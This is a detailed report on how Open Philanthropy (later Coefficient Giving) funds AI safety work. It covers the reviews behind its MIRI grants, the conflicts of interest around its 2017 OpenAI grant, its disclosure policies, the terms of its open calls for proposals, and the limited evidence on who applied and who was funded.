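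The fifth result, on "logical induction", was unpublished, and MIRI wanted it kept confidential. It concerned how to assign sensible probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computing to check. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after MIRI presented it to them, so the precaution about Christiano didn't fully cover the result MIRI considered its most impressive.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisors then met the staff for a full day to compare impressions.

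Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, though one paper was a clear exception and they disagreed about another. After talking to the advisors, staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors generally didn't think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so the advisors were at least right to take that scenario seriously.

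MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. This claim is hard to refute, and the staff acknowledged that they had found no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the subject more deeply, having thought about it the longest. His past collaboration could also have made him more sympathetic. The same experience would produce both effects, so a funder can't easily separate them.

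Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The staff were unsure of their own assessment, saw value in supporting an unusual point of view, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem. They thought one could argue for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

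In October 2017, sooner than it had planned, Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI at $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to a very positive review of MIRI's logical induction work by a machine learning researcher with an interest in safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more AI grants, so a larger one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

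On balance, the advisors' opinions still left the staff sceptical of MIRI's research. The staff went ahead with the grant because the review made it more credible that the research had a small chance of being very valuable. This fits Karnofsky's argument against averaging reviewers' scores, since one enthusiast counted for more than several doubters. It also means the advisors had no veto. But few applicants could expect the same treatment. MIRI had known the staff for years, and an applicant they didn't know would probably have received nothing with the same reviews in 2016.

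### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published its reasons for recommending the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was 60 times the size of MIRI's first grant and would be paid in equal parts over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's staff justified the grant mainly by this partnership, which they hoped would give them some influence at a lab that might build transformative AI.

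According to the grant page, Open Philanthropy's staff, rather than an advisor, proposed the partnership after OpenAI approached them about money for safety research. The staff then talked to their technical advisors, OpenAI's leaders, other laboratories and safety organisations.

By then, two of the four advisors named in the MIRI review worked for OpenAI. Under "Relationship disclosures", the page stated that:

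- Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers and technical advisors to Open Philanthropy
- both lived in the same house as Karnofsky
- Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy didn't disclose whether Amodei or Christiano had advised on this grant or recused themselves, who investigated the grant, or whether anyone without such ties had independently reviewed the decision. Elsewhere on the page, it presented "informal relationships" between the two organisations as an advantage because they would help communication.

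This doesn't show that the ties caused the grant. Open Philanthropy's staff gave other reasons, including that OpenAI would likely be important if transformative AI came soon and that they were comfortable providing only part of its income. OpenAI has since become one of the most important AI developers. But Open Philanthropy's belief that OpenAI was one of the two best candidates rested largely on advice from a group that included OpenAI employees. Readers in 2017 could see this conflict of interest but couldn't tell what anyone had done about it.

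### Conflicts of interest

The OpenAI grant is an extreme case. More often, an advisor may have to judge a competitor, a former collaborator or a friend, or may recommend a topic on which their own group later seeks funding. Even sincere advice will tend to favour work like the advisor's own, because researchers usually work on problems they consider important.

Karnofsky had a similar worry in 2016. He saw a risk that his closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community, which tries to do good as effectively as possible, would form an "echo chamber" that reinforced Open Philanthropy's belief that AI risk mattered. He didn't consider this fatal. Around that time, his staff asked 35 AI researchers with whom they had no strong relationship to discuss the plans, and spoke to 25 of them. They made a particular effort to find critics and met fewer strong sceptics than expected,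 but this is less reassuring because a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk.

The usual defence is that the field is small and the people able to judge the work often do it themselves. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, ruling out every grant that involved a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best opportunities.

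The MIRI review supports this defence only in part. Open Philanthropy found outside academics to assess technical quality, and they broadly agreed with its advisors. But it relied on the advisors rather than the academics to decide whether the research would reduce the risks of AI, and the advisors were much closer to the subject and to MIRI. A funder could therefore send more of the technical questions to outsiders, but it would still struggle to find independent judges of what matters for safety.

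The shortage of qualified people must be less severe now than in 2016, because the field has grown a lot. But Coefficient Giving pays for much of that growth, and many potential reviewers are its grantees or hope to be, so even those with no connection to an applicant may have reasons to please the funder.

The published rules focus on staff. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary current in June 2026, requires every grant investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants, and to update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored. In an earlier version, Open Philanthropy gave the example of an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee.

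The legal team reads the lists and recommends what to do, in consultation with the leadership. A close relationship doesn't automatically lead to recusal, and the investigator may only have to tell the people approving the grant about it. In more serious cases, someone independent reviews the proposal, or the investigator withdraws. The rules take the small size of the field into account, since the choice depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available.

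The summary also generally discourages staff from joining non-profit boards, especially those of current or potential grantees, and suggests becoming board observers or sharing detailed feedback instead. That would discourage an arrangement like Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, though the policy allows exceptions.

The policy has no specific provision for outside advisors. It applies to "all Coefficient Giving team members", and a researcher at an AI company who reads three proposals a year may not count as one. Advisors could have separate agreements that require them to declare conflicts. If so, the terms don't appear to be public.

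Disclosure under these rules is mostly internal. Open Philanthropy used to publish relevant relationships in its grant write-ups, and the 2015 Future of Life Institute page lists many. According to the page, MIRI had submitted two proposals while its former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, worked for GiveWell, then closely tied to Open Philanthropy. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI page appeared, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing these disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. It said some had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important for understanding a grant.

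The privacy concern is reasonable, particularly for romantic relationships, but it applies much less to professional ties, such as a grantee advising the funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives smaller grants in the same field, considered a different approach in *Request for Feedback*, a draft of its conflict policy. The fund proposed few recusals, although a current or recent romantic relationship with an applicant would require one. Partly to compensate, it aimed to disclose all relevant conflicts when recommending a grant.

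Steinhardt went on to run a laboratory at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for its operations. In May 2025 it recommended a further $2,587,634 over three years for computing power, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025). His laboratory works on alignment and would have been an obvious candidate for funding without any connection to the funder. But without public disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether he was still advising Open Philanthropy when its staff approved the money, or what precautions they took if he was.

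## Open calls for proposals and how they work

Open Philanthropy's first experience of an open call was one that the Future of Life Institute ran in the first half of 2015. Open Philanthropy has since run its own calls for technical research, policy work, tests of AI systems and training programmes. It kept one open for more than a year and closed another after giving out only $2 million.

### From 2015 to 2023

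The Future of Life Institute invited research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and a panel judged the proposals in two rounds. Open Philanthropy settled on its $1,186,000 contribution late in the process, but its staff and advisors influenced the selection well before then. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Dario Amodei helped staff read applications and also joined the review panel, where he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and staff believed that these would have failed without his support. Four eventually won grants.

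About eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though the institute might have funded some of them anyway by shrinking other grants. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight were going fairly well.

The staff had some worries about open calls. Researchers could describe work they would have done anyway as safety research. Some applicants had been confused by the rules on overheads or uneasy about who sat on the panel. Many projects were also surprisingly cheap, averaging around $60,000 a year, less than the staff would expect a single graduate student to cost. Howie Lempel, who had handled the call for Open Philanthropy, thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time.

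In its AI Fellowship for doctoral students, Open Philanthropy put more weight on the applicant. It wanted fellows to work out for themselves which research was most valuable.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over at most two years, whether they worked in a university, at a company or alone. Each project had to fit one of four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, or truthful and honest AI. Proposals were due by 10 January 2022, and staff expected to make final decisions by late March. Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months. The grants were not renewable, though staff might invite the best grantees to apply for larger grants. The grants totaled $16,604,737, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment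 Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Open Philanthropy's earlier page of the same title gave a total of $14,459,002.

No broad technical call followed for three years. In 2023 Open Philanthropy listed six programmes that took applications, covering student organisers, career changes, outreach projects, new university courses, undergraduate scholarships and translation. None of them took applications for alignment experiments.

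That changed a little in November, when Cotra (2023), in *Two New Requests for Proposals*, announced two calls about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. One was for benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for language-model *agents*, which use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal over many steps. Open Philanthropy expected to give $300,000 to $3 million per project, over six months to two years. The other call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, covered almost any other way of studying what these models could do in practice, including surveys, interviews and randomised trials. Staff warned that they were more likely to reject proposals to this broader call, because the quality would vary more.

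Ajeya Cotra had been putting off a general technical call for lack of staff. The benchmark call was probably easier to manage because its eligibility rules were specific. A project had to produce a set of tasks and report how at least one agent performed on them. Proposals to build better agents, or to test whether models refuse harmful requests, were ineligible.

### The main terms

Two more calls for AI research opened in early 2025. The larger one, for technical safety research, is described below. The other was a successor to the 2023 benchmark call. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* invited proposals for harder benchmarks, research on the science of testing, and better ways to give outside testers access to models. The 2023 call had asked for at least one task that would take an ordinary expert a few hours, while the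 new one asked for tasks that would probably take world-class experts days. Unlike the earlier call, it also required new benchmarks to concern catastrophic risks. Part of the reason was that models were already close to the top score on some existing tests.

The table gives the main terms of these calls and of several others discussed below. A dash means only that the table gives no figure.

| When | Subject | Open to | Grant size | Budget or final total | First step |
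|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Robust and beneficial AI (Future of Life Institute) | Individuals and organisations | About $60,000 a year on average for many projects | About $6M, plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy | First-round application |
| By 2021 | AI Fellowship | Doctoral students | – | – | Application |
| 2021–22 | Alignment of deep learning systems | Anyone | Up to $1M over two years | $16.6M awarded | Project proposal |
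| Nov 2023–Jul 2024 | Benchmarks for language-model agents | Anyone | $300,000–$3M | $25M awarded | EOI |
| Nov 2023–May 2024 | Real-world impacts of language models | Anyone | – | $2M awarded | EOI |
| 2024–Jan 2026 | AI governance | Anyone, in any country | Usually $200,000–$2M a year at first | No fixed number of grants | EOI, up to an hour's work |
| Feb–Apr 2025 | Technical AI safety | Anyone, including newcomers | $50,000–$5M | About $40M planned | 300-word EOI |
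| Early 2025 | Capability evaluations | Projects in any of three areas | – | – | EOI |
| To Feb 2026 | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning | Individuals and organisations | $100,000–$1M | $8–10M planned, later reduced | Short proposal |
| To Aug 2026 | Global health and transformative AI | Individuals and organisations worldwide | Under $100,000 to $10M | $10–30M planned | Depends on the size of the request |
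| Still open | Capacity building for AI risks | Individuals and organisations | About $300,000 on average | – | Application |
| Still open | Career development and transition | Individuals | – | – | Application |

The first step matters to applicants because most of them never get past it. The 2021 call asked every applicant for a project proposal. Most of the later research calls started with a short expression of interest, so applicants rejected at that stage had spent about an hour.

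### The 2025 technical call, step by step

The technical team planned to spend about $40 million over five months and could have spent substantially more if the applications were good enough. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy called the call for proposals partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. It therefore wanted people to apply even if they weren't sure that their project fitted or that they would accept a grant. For example, someone looking for a university post could ask for money to start a laboratory while still considering a job in industry.

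The 21 research areas fell into five clusters: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, "trust from first principles", and alternative approaches to reducing AI risks.

Suppose an academic in the United States wanted $500,000 for a two-year project and submitted an expression of interest, limited to 300 words, on 1 March 2025. The staff aimed to reply within two weeks. If they were interested, they would ask for a full proposal with details of the research plan, organisation, timeline and budget. They recommended sending it within six weeks, which here meant by late April, and tried to decide about two months after receiving it. The academic could therefore expect a decision around the end of June. American universities waited a median of 50 days for payment after approval in 2024, so the money might arrive in mid-August.

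This timetable assumes that the academic used all six weeks and that the staff met their own targets. For a small grant, a short video call might be the only conversation before the decision, while a larger grant involved more discussion of the staff's main doubts. The staff also hoped to move faster on some requests that covered only research expenses, such as fees for using a company's AI model.

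Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. According to the technical team's *Request for Proposals*, the money could pay for a single project, a new academic's laboratory, general support for an existing research organisation, or the creation of a new one. New organisations had to meet a higher standard and undergo more checks. Graduate students could also apply, for instance if they needed more computing power than their department could provide.

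The team capped *indirect costs*, the share of a grant that a university takes for overheads such as buildings and administration, at 10% of direct costs. On $500,000 of salaries and computing, the university could add at most $50,000. American research universities usually charge the federal government a much higher rate, so some applicants would have had to negotiate with their administrators. The staff suggested that if a university waived overheads on gifts, they might be able to structure the grant as a gift.

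The deadlines were fairly soft. The call closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for people whom the staff had told to "revise and resubmit". Newcomers could also use it, though they faced a high bar and slower replies. The staff then dropped the July deadline for full proposals and said they would consider them into August and September, with the bar rising as they moved to other work. An applicant who read only the closing date might have given up too early, although applying earlier gave a proposal a better chance.

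### How the AI governance call differed

The governance team intended to run a permanent call for proposals. The call covered six subject areas, including law, international coordination, the policies of AI companies and technical work that supports regulation. Staff asked applicants who already had a plan to spend no more than an hour on the expression of interest, and expected the full proposal to take two to six hours.

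For the governance call, Open Philanthropy aimed to answer short forms within three weeks, and most within one. A full proposal got a reply within another three weeks, but that reply covered only whether to begin an investigation. The technical team's two-month target was for the funding decision itself, so the governance call was probably slower than it looks by comparison.

Unsuccessful applicants usually got no feedback on their expressions of interest. The staff expected many submissions and understandably wanted to save their time for the most promising proposals, but applicants couldn't tell whether their idea was bad, their form was badly written or their project fell outside the team's interests. In the technical call, some applicants did receive a "revise and resubmit" response, so they knew it was worth trying again.

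The governance team was more open about its criteria. Its *Request for Proposals* listed these considerations:

- whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risks from AI
- the applicant's track record, or other signs of promise
- the applicant's strategic judgment
- how well the applicant understood what could go wrong
- whether the budget was reasonable for what the project might achieve
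- the scale of the grant.

The staff looked mainly at the first three when reading expressions of interest. Two of those concern the applicant more than the project, and staff can't learn much about a person's judgment from an hour's writing. I suspect that applicants with a well-known employer or a paper the staff had already read did better at this stage, even if nobody intended it.

The team usually preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and to consider renewal once there was some evidence of success. It wanted other funders to take projects needing less than $200,000 a year, but people could still apply for smaller amounts if those funders had turned them down. Someone with a $60,000 project might therefore spend months being rejected by other funders before applying.

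Applicants to the call could also let the staff share their materials with other funders, an option that a single funder's form normally lacks. More than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures had asked to hear about promising grants.

The governance team advised existing grantees to contact the investigator who had handled their latest grant instead of starting with the form, though some would still end up submitting an expression of interest. It makes sense not to ask a known group to introduce itself again, but this advice also meant that a think tank on its second grant could ask staff what to propose, while a competitor applying for the first time had to rely on the website.

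### Filters written into the calls

An open call lets anyone apply, but staff decide which topics they want proposals on before they publish it. The technical team acknowledged that it had favoured areas its grant evaluators knew. It marked eight of the 21 research areas on its list as favourites, including four of the five in adversarial machine learning. It expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to listed areas, so a researcher with an unlisted idea could apply but probably had a lower chance of being funded.

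It makes sense to choose familiar areas because staff can judge a proposal much faster when they know the literature. They can probably also tell more easily when researchers are just continuing their existing work under a safety heading, which was one of the worries after the 2015 call. But choosing familiar areas also means that the staff's knowledge limits the open call as well as their own search. If nobody on the team follows a branch of mathematics, they are unlikely to find its researchers themselves or to invite them to apply.

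In August 2021, Open Philanthropy posted a draft of its call for alignment proposals on a forum for researchers and asked for feedback. It was open to nearly any change, including to the call's structure, but was unlikely to add or remove research directions.

The benchmark call had stricter eligibility rules, but they were easy to check. Staff also gave examples of eligible projects, including a set of tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In a footnote, they disclosed that METR had started as a team inside an organisation founded by Paul Christiano, who was married to the call's leader, Cotra. He was also one of 13 outsiders thanked for commenting on an earlier draft. Staff said that the examples would not all be equally strong candidates. Still, METR had an obvious advantage because its work had helped to define what the call was looking for, and readers could know about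 its connection to Cotra only because staff published it.

The governance team gave more weight to who was applying. It expected most of the research projects it funded to be led by someone with a record of good research, and generally preferred work done at or with an established institution such as a think tank or academic laboratory. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. People without a track record could still win a grant if the project was especially promising and well defined, and the staff suggested that they name experienced advisors. A young researcher in Washington or London might find advisors with a few emails, but it would be harder for someone in a city where nobody works on AI policy.

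The team was looking for established competence rather than personal connections. A stranger with ten good papers and a university post would pass these tests easily, while an independent researcher who knew the staff might fail them. The team was most likely to miss beginners with a good idea. It also invited applications from across the political spectrum and expected many strong applicants to disagree with its views, although it warned that familiarity with those views would probably help.

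The *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting put great weight on relevant experience but especially encouraged people without academic credentials to apply. It mentioned that applicants could point to a successful app or experience as a forecaster. Companies and individuals faced a higher bar than non-profits.

Open Philanthropy can also raise its standards while a call is open. In October 2024 the governance team reported that it had received more strong applications than it could handle. It kept the form open but said it would now reject some proposals that it would previously have taken further. A think tank that applied in November could therefore have been rejected even if an equally good one that applied in September had advanced.

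### Why calls close

Some calls close at a deadline. The two from 2023 were open-ended. The call for research on impacts closed in May 2024, after the team had awarded $2 million, and the benchmark call closed that July, after $25 million. The team awarded far less through the impacts call even though it was much broader. The staff had encouraged people to use the benchmark call whenever their project fitted it, and had expected to reject a higher share of applications to the impacts call.

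The governance call closed on 25 January 2026 for lack of staff time, although money was available. The team said it was pleased with the applications it had funded and expected its total giving to grow that year, but it had decided to spend more of its time looking for important gaps and trying to fill them, and less on this call. It expected to run more governance calls eventually but didn't say when.

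A growing budget doesn't necessarily mean more chances to apply. The team thinks an hour spent recruiting a founder does more good than an hour spent reading short applications. It may well be right, especially if it has already funded the best groups that were going to apply, but it hasn't published the figures that would show this, such as how its open-call grants compared with the grants it found itself. People with a sensible policy project and no contact on the team lost the most.

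Less commonly, a funder may scale back a call after people have applied. Coefficient Giving had planned to award $8–10 million through its AI forecasting call, which closed to applications on 7 February 2026. On 25 February, it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. The staff contacted every applicant and promised to evaluate the submitted proposals, but expected to fund fewer projects than originally announced. The first form was short, so most applicants had not yet worked for weeks on a full proposal.

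### The calls of 2026

Coefficient Giving continued to use open calls despite these closures. The AI forecasting call closed in February, and by the end of the summer several more had opened, some of them very large. Another *Request for Proposals*, for a global health programme called Launchpad Funds that is unconnected with AI, offered between $200,000 and more than $50 million to new or growing funds. The governance team's decision seems to have been its own choice about how to use its staff, since other teams were opening calls.

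Some of the new calls related to AI indirectly. Coefficient Giving accepted expressions of interest of up to 500 words until 11 May for work on engineered biological threats, citing the risk that AI could make them easier to develop. A *Request for Proposals* for organisations that help people with their careers closed on 20 April and used a single, full application form instead of an expression of interest.

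The most relevant call was on global health and transformative AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* advertised it to the university's researchers in June. The call offered $10–30 million to prepare health systems and poorer countries for a world drastically changed by AI. For example, a think tank might study how a government could raise revenue if AI reduced the number of taxable jobs. The AI teams continued to handle catastrophic risks, and the call excluded projects that merely used AI as a tool to improve health or education.

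Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* required more paperwork for larger requests. Applicants requesting less than $100,000 would get a decision on their first application. For requests between $100,000 and $1 million, the staff might decide at once or ask further questions. For requests above $1 million, the first application served as an expression of interest, and the staff invited selected applicants to write a full proposal. This seems a better design than the governance team's, which sent small projects to other funders first.

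The staff were also particularly keen to start new organisations and bring newcomers into the subject, and they welcomed applicants who had never worked on the future of AI. The governance team, by contrast, had preferred established researchers and institutions. The difference arose partly because few people had a track record in the new subject, but it also shows that a funder can write a call to attract outsiders.

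That call closed on 21 August. As of early October 2026, people working on AI safety could still apply to these:

- Project Tailwind, for people who want to found an AI safety organisation
- the capacity building programme
- career development and transition funding, for individuals who want to study or move into the field
- a programme for courses, conferences and other events, which covers AI along with other subjects.

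The capacity building programme is the broadest of the four. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers training, events, local groups, podcasts, books and much else. Coefficient Giving promises most decisions within three months. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice for the university's scientists, puts the average grant at around $300,000. The programme is not meant for research, so a professor could get money for a summer school on AI safety but probably not for the laboratory's experiments. In August 2026, the programme's page still directed people whose projects fitted the governance call to apply there, seven months after that call had closed.

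The events programme is easy to overlook because its title doesn't mention AI. *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, lists fellowships, internships, seminars and retreats among the activities the programme can fund, for people at any career stage.

Existing groups that want money for technical or policy research don't fit any of the four well. Small projects can apply at any time to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. A $2 million request from an established laboratory is too large for that fund, and the laboratory can't apply to Project Tailwind unless it wants to found something new.

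## Who applied and who was funded through open calls

An open call can bring in applicants whom the funder's staff would never have met, change who gets funded, and change who is still working on AI safety several years later. It can have one of these effects without the others. A call could attract hundreds of applicants new to the staff and still mostly fund people they already knew, or it could fund many newcomers who return to their previous subjects when their grants end.

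To learn whether a call changed who applied, a researcher would need to know which applicants the staff had already met and whom they were already considering through their own search. The most useful figure for judging whether the call changed who got funded would be the share of first-time grantees among its awards, compared with the share among the funder's other grants that year. Even if the call's share were higher, staff might have found some of those first-time grantees without it.

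Whether people stayed in the field is the hardest outcome to measure. Somebody would have to follow recipients and narrowly rejected applicants for several years and compare how many in each group still worked on safety.

Open Philanthropy has published some counts of applicants and some lists of recipients, but it doesn't seem to have published any of these comparisons.

### The 2015 call

Elon Musk provided most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's call. In March, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million, despite the short notice and unusual topic. The reviewers invited the strongest quarter, about 75, to write full proposals. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million over three years.

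About one in eight applicants won a grant, but the winners received only about 7% of the money all applicants requested. This is probably partly because the organisers lowered the average grant to fund more projects, a decision that worried some applicants.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 review of the call doesn't count how many of the 37 teams were new to AI safety. The nearest figure is the eight grants that Open Philanthropy identified as going to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who were "somewhat likely" to have pursued similar projects anyway. Some of the other 29 grants may also have gone to members of that community, and an academic outside it could have worked on AI safety for years.

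The review is more useful on whether the call created new work. Daniel Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. The review also listed nine others that Open Philanthropy might have funded itself and that seemed unlikely to have happened without the call. Those nine were about a quarter of the total. The staff had little confidence in these judgments because they hadn't studied the projects in depth. They also counted only projects they liked, so they may have undercounted the new work the call created.

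There is less evidence on which grantees kept working on safety. By the time of the review, the institute credited the call with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These totals don't distinguish researchers who took a brief interest in safety from those who built a career on it. Open Philanthropy's staff believed that the call had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider working on safety, but they were unsure how large this effect was. They thought their own money had contributed relatively little to it, because the call would have gone ahead without them.

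### The AI Fellowship

The fellowship for doctoral students provides the longest series of figures. In 2018, Open Philanthropy chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) gives a similar number of applicants, and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) gives more than twice as many.

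| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share chosen | Estimated cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | Under 4% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | Under 5% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | Under 3% | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 5 | 1.3% | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | – | 11 | – | $1,840,000 |

The sources differ on the number of fellows in 2021 and the total cost. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows at a cost of about $1 million, but described five people. Good Ventures reports five fellows and $1.3 million, which better fits the five people described.

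From 2018 to 2021, the number of applicants to the fellowship more than doubled, while the number of fellows fell from seven to five. Over the four years, the staff chose 30 fellows from more than 1,100 applications, although a student who applied twice would count twice in the application total.

The kind of student chosen may also have changed. None of the seven biographies from 2018 mentions alignment. Those fellows worked on subjects such as safe robotics, language and game theory, and one, Noam Brown, had built the first AI system to beat top players at no-limit poker. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022), at least six of the 11 biographies mention aligning AI with what people want or value. Three fellows had already worked or interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Five had also won fellowships from the Future of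 Life Institute, which paid half their costs.

One explanation is that the fellowship increasingly went to students who were already in the field. Another is that alignment had become a more common word in machine learning by 2022, so students with similar interests described them differently. The applicants' statements would help settle this, but they aren't public.

Some fellows also had a link to the funder through their supervisors. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's early technical advisors, supervised or co-supervised two fellows in the 2020 class and one in the 2021 class. He may have recommended them, or his research may have attracted the kind of student the fellowship was meant for.

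The staff advertised outside the safety community. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, invited members of the Women in Machine Learning mailing list to apply for the 2022 class. The 2022 class is the only one without a published number of applicants, so the effect of the advertising is unknown.

The 2022 class may have been the last, since Open Philanthropy's website still listed no later class in mid-2025. All 41 fellows' names are public, so anyone could look up which of them still work on AI safety. That wouldn't show how many would have done so without the fellowship. Most already had places at leading universities and could probably have finished their doctorates with other funding.

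### The 2021 call for alignment projects

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the number of applicants to its 2021 call, but it named 24 recipients when it announced $14,459,002 in grants. If those 24 received all the money, they averaged about $600,000 each. The announcement introduces the list with "Recipients include", so there may have been others, especially as the total later grew.

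Twenty of the 24 have an institution beside their name. Nineteen of these were at universities or similar institutes, and the other was Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Eighteen of the 20 were in the United States and two were in Canada. The remaining four are listed without an institution, possibly because they worked independently.

The call was open to anyone but mostly funded North American academics. Without a list of applicants, there is no way to tell whether the staff preferred them or few others applied. Professors are used to writing proposals and have students ready to do the work, so they may well have made up most of the strong applicants.

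An established professor can still be new to AI safety. Seven of the recipients worked on improving human feedback and another seven on truthful AI. Both subjects are close to ordinary research on language models, so a specialist in language could have started working on them without changing fields. The call might have been that person's first contact with the funder.

At least one recipient was already known to Open Philanthropy. Ruth Fong, who won a grant as a researcher at Princeton, had been an AI Fellow in 2018. She was still doing related work four years later, which is some evidence that the fellowship kept people in the field.

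There may be other recipients like Fong, however. Counting those who had earlier grants would require searching Open Philanthropy's records for every name, including grants made to a university or laboratory instead of the individual. Counting those with earlier safety publications would be harder, because somebody would need to decide which publications qualify. Fong, for example, worked on interpretability as a student, but many people who study it have no particular interest in catastrophic risks.

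David Bau of Northeastern University received further support after the call. In November 2022, seven months after his first award, Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models. Open Philanthropy (2024) then recommended another $1,095,017 over two years. A smaller grant, which Open Philanthropy originally listed as $116,072, paid for Sam Marks to work as a postdoctoral researcher in Bau's laboratory.

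The call seems to have worked well in Bau's case. The staff could try out a professor on one project before supporting him for years, and the money also gave a younger researcher a place to work on interpretability. His later grants don't mention the call, so a reader who saw only the 2024 grant would have to trace two earlier awards back to April 2022 to learn that he had applied through it. The staff may also have already known him when he applied.

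Bau may not be typical. He is easy to trace because the later grants name him, whereas a grant that names only a university could support any of its professors. Counting renewals would also miss people who stayed in the field with other funding.

### Calls since 2023

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the number of applicants to either of its 2023 calls.

The benchmark call reached people outside the usual safety groups. In the forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) pointed out that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were themselves developing AI agents, and worried that the money would help make AI more capable. One of these grants gave Princeton $1,045,620 for a benchmark of how well agents handle software engineering.

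This is partly because of what the call asked for. People who build agents are likely to be good at designing tests for them, and a good test helps developers as well as safety researchers. But a call that reaches beyond the staff's contacts will also reach people who don't share the staff's concerns, and it is hard to exclude them without losing other newcomers. Counting new grantees therefore isn't enough to show that a call has enlarged the field of AI safety.

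Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how many expressions of interest it received in its 2025 technical call, how many full proposals it invited, how many grants it made, how much it finally spent, or what share of the grantees were first-time recipients. That call should have produced the best evidence of who applied and who was funded, because measuring demand was one of its purposes.

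At the team's average grant size for 2025, the planned $40 million would have paid for about 50 grants, or about a quarter of the team's giving that year. The real numbers could easily be different, because the $40 million was only a plan and grants varied widely in size.

A count of applications could overstate how many researchers wanted funding. The technical team's *Request for Proposals* allowed people to submit several expressions of interest, so 1,000 forms could come from far fewer than 1,000 researchers, some of them undecided about taking a grant.

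The public record does identify a few of the winners:

- Redwood Research received $1.1 million to work with outside researchers on projects related to the call. Good Ventures states that the grant came through the call.
- Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants, according to a university notice reproduced in Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025).

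These examples are too few to support any estimate, but they suggest why a single figure for the share of "insiders" could mislead. Redwood didn't need an open call to get the staff's attention, but its grant supported collaborations with people outside the organisation, who might have been new to the funder. A list of recipients would show only Redwood's name. It is unclear from the notice whether Sun had dealt with Open Philanthropy before.

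Even less information is available about the AI governance call. The closing notice on its *Request for Proposals* gives no numbers. The best evidence of demand is the surplus of strong applications that the team reported in October 2024. The team had planned to answer every expression of interest, so it presumably knows how many it received.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published the sort of figures that are missing for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, three months after Open Philanthropy's technical call closed to most applicants. The project's partners include governments, charities and AI companies. Its first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

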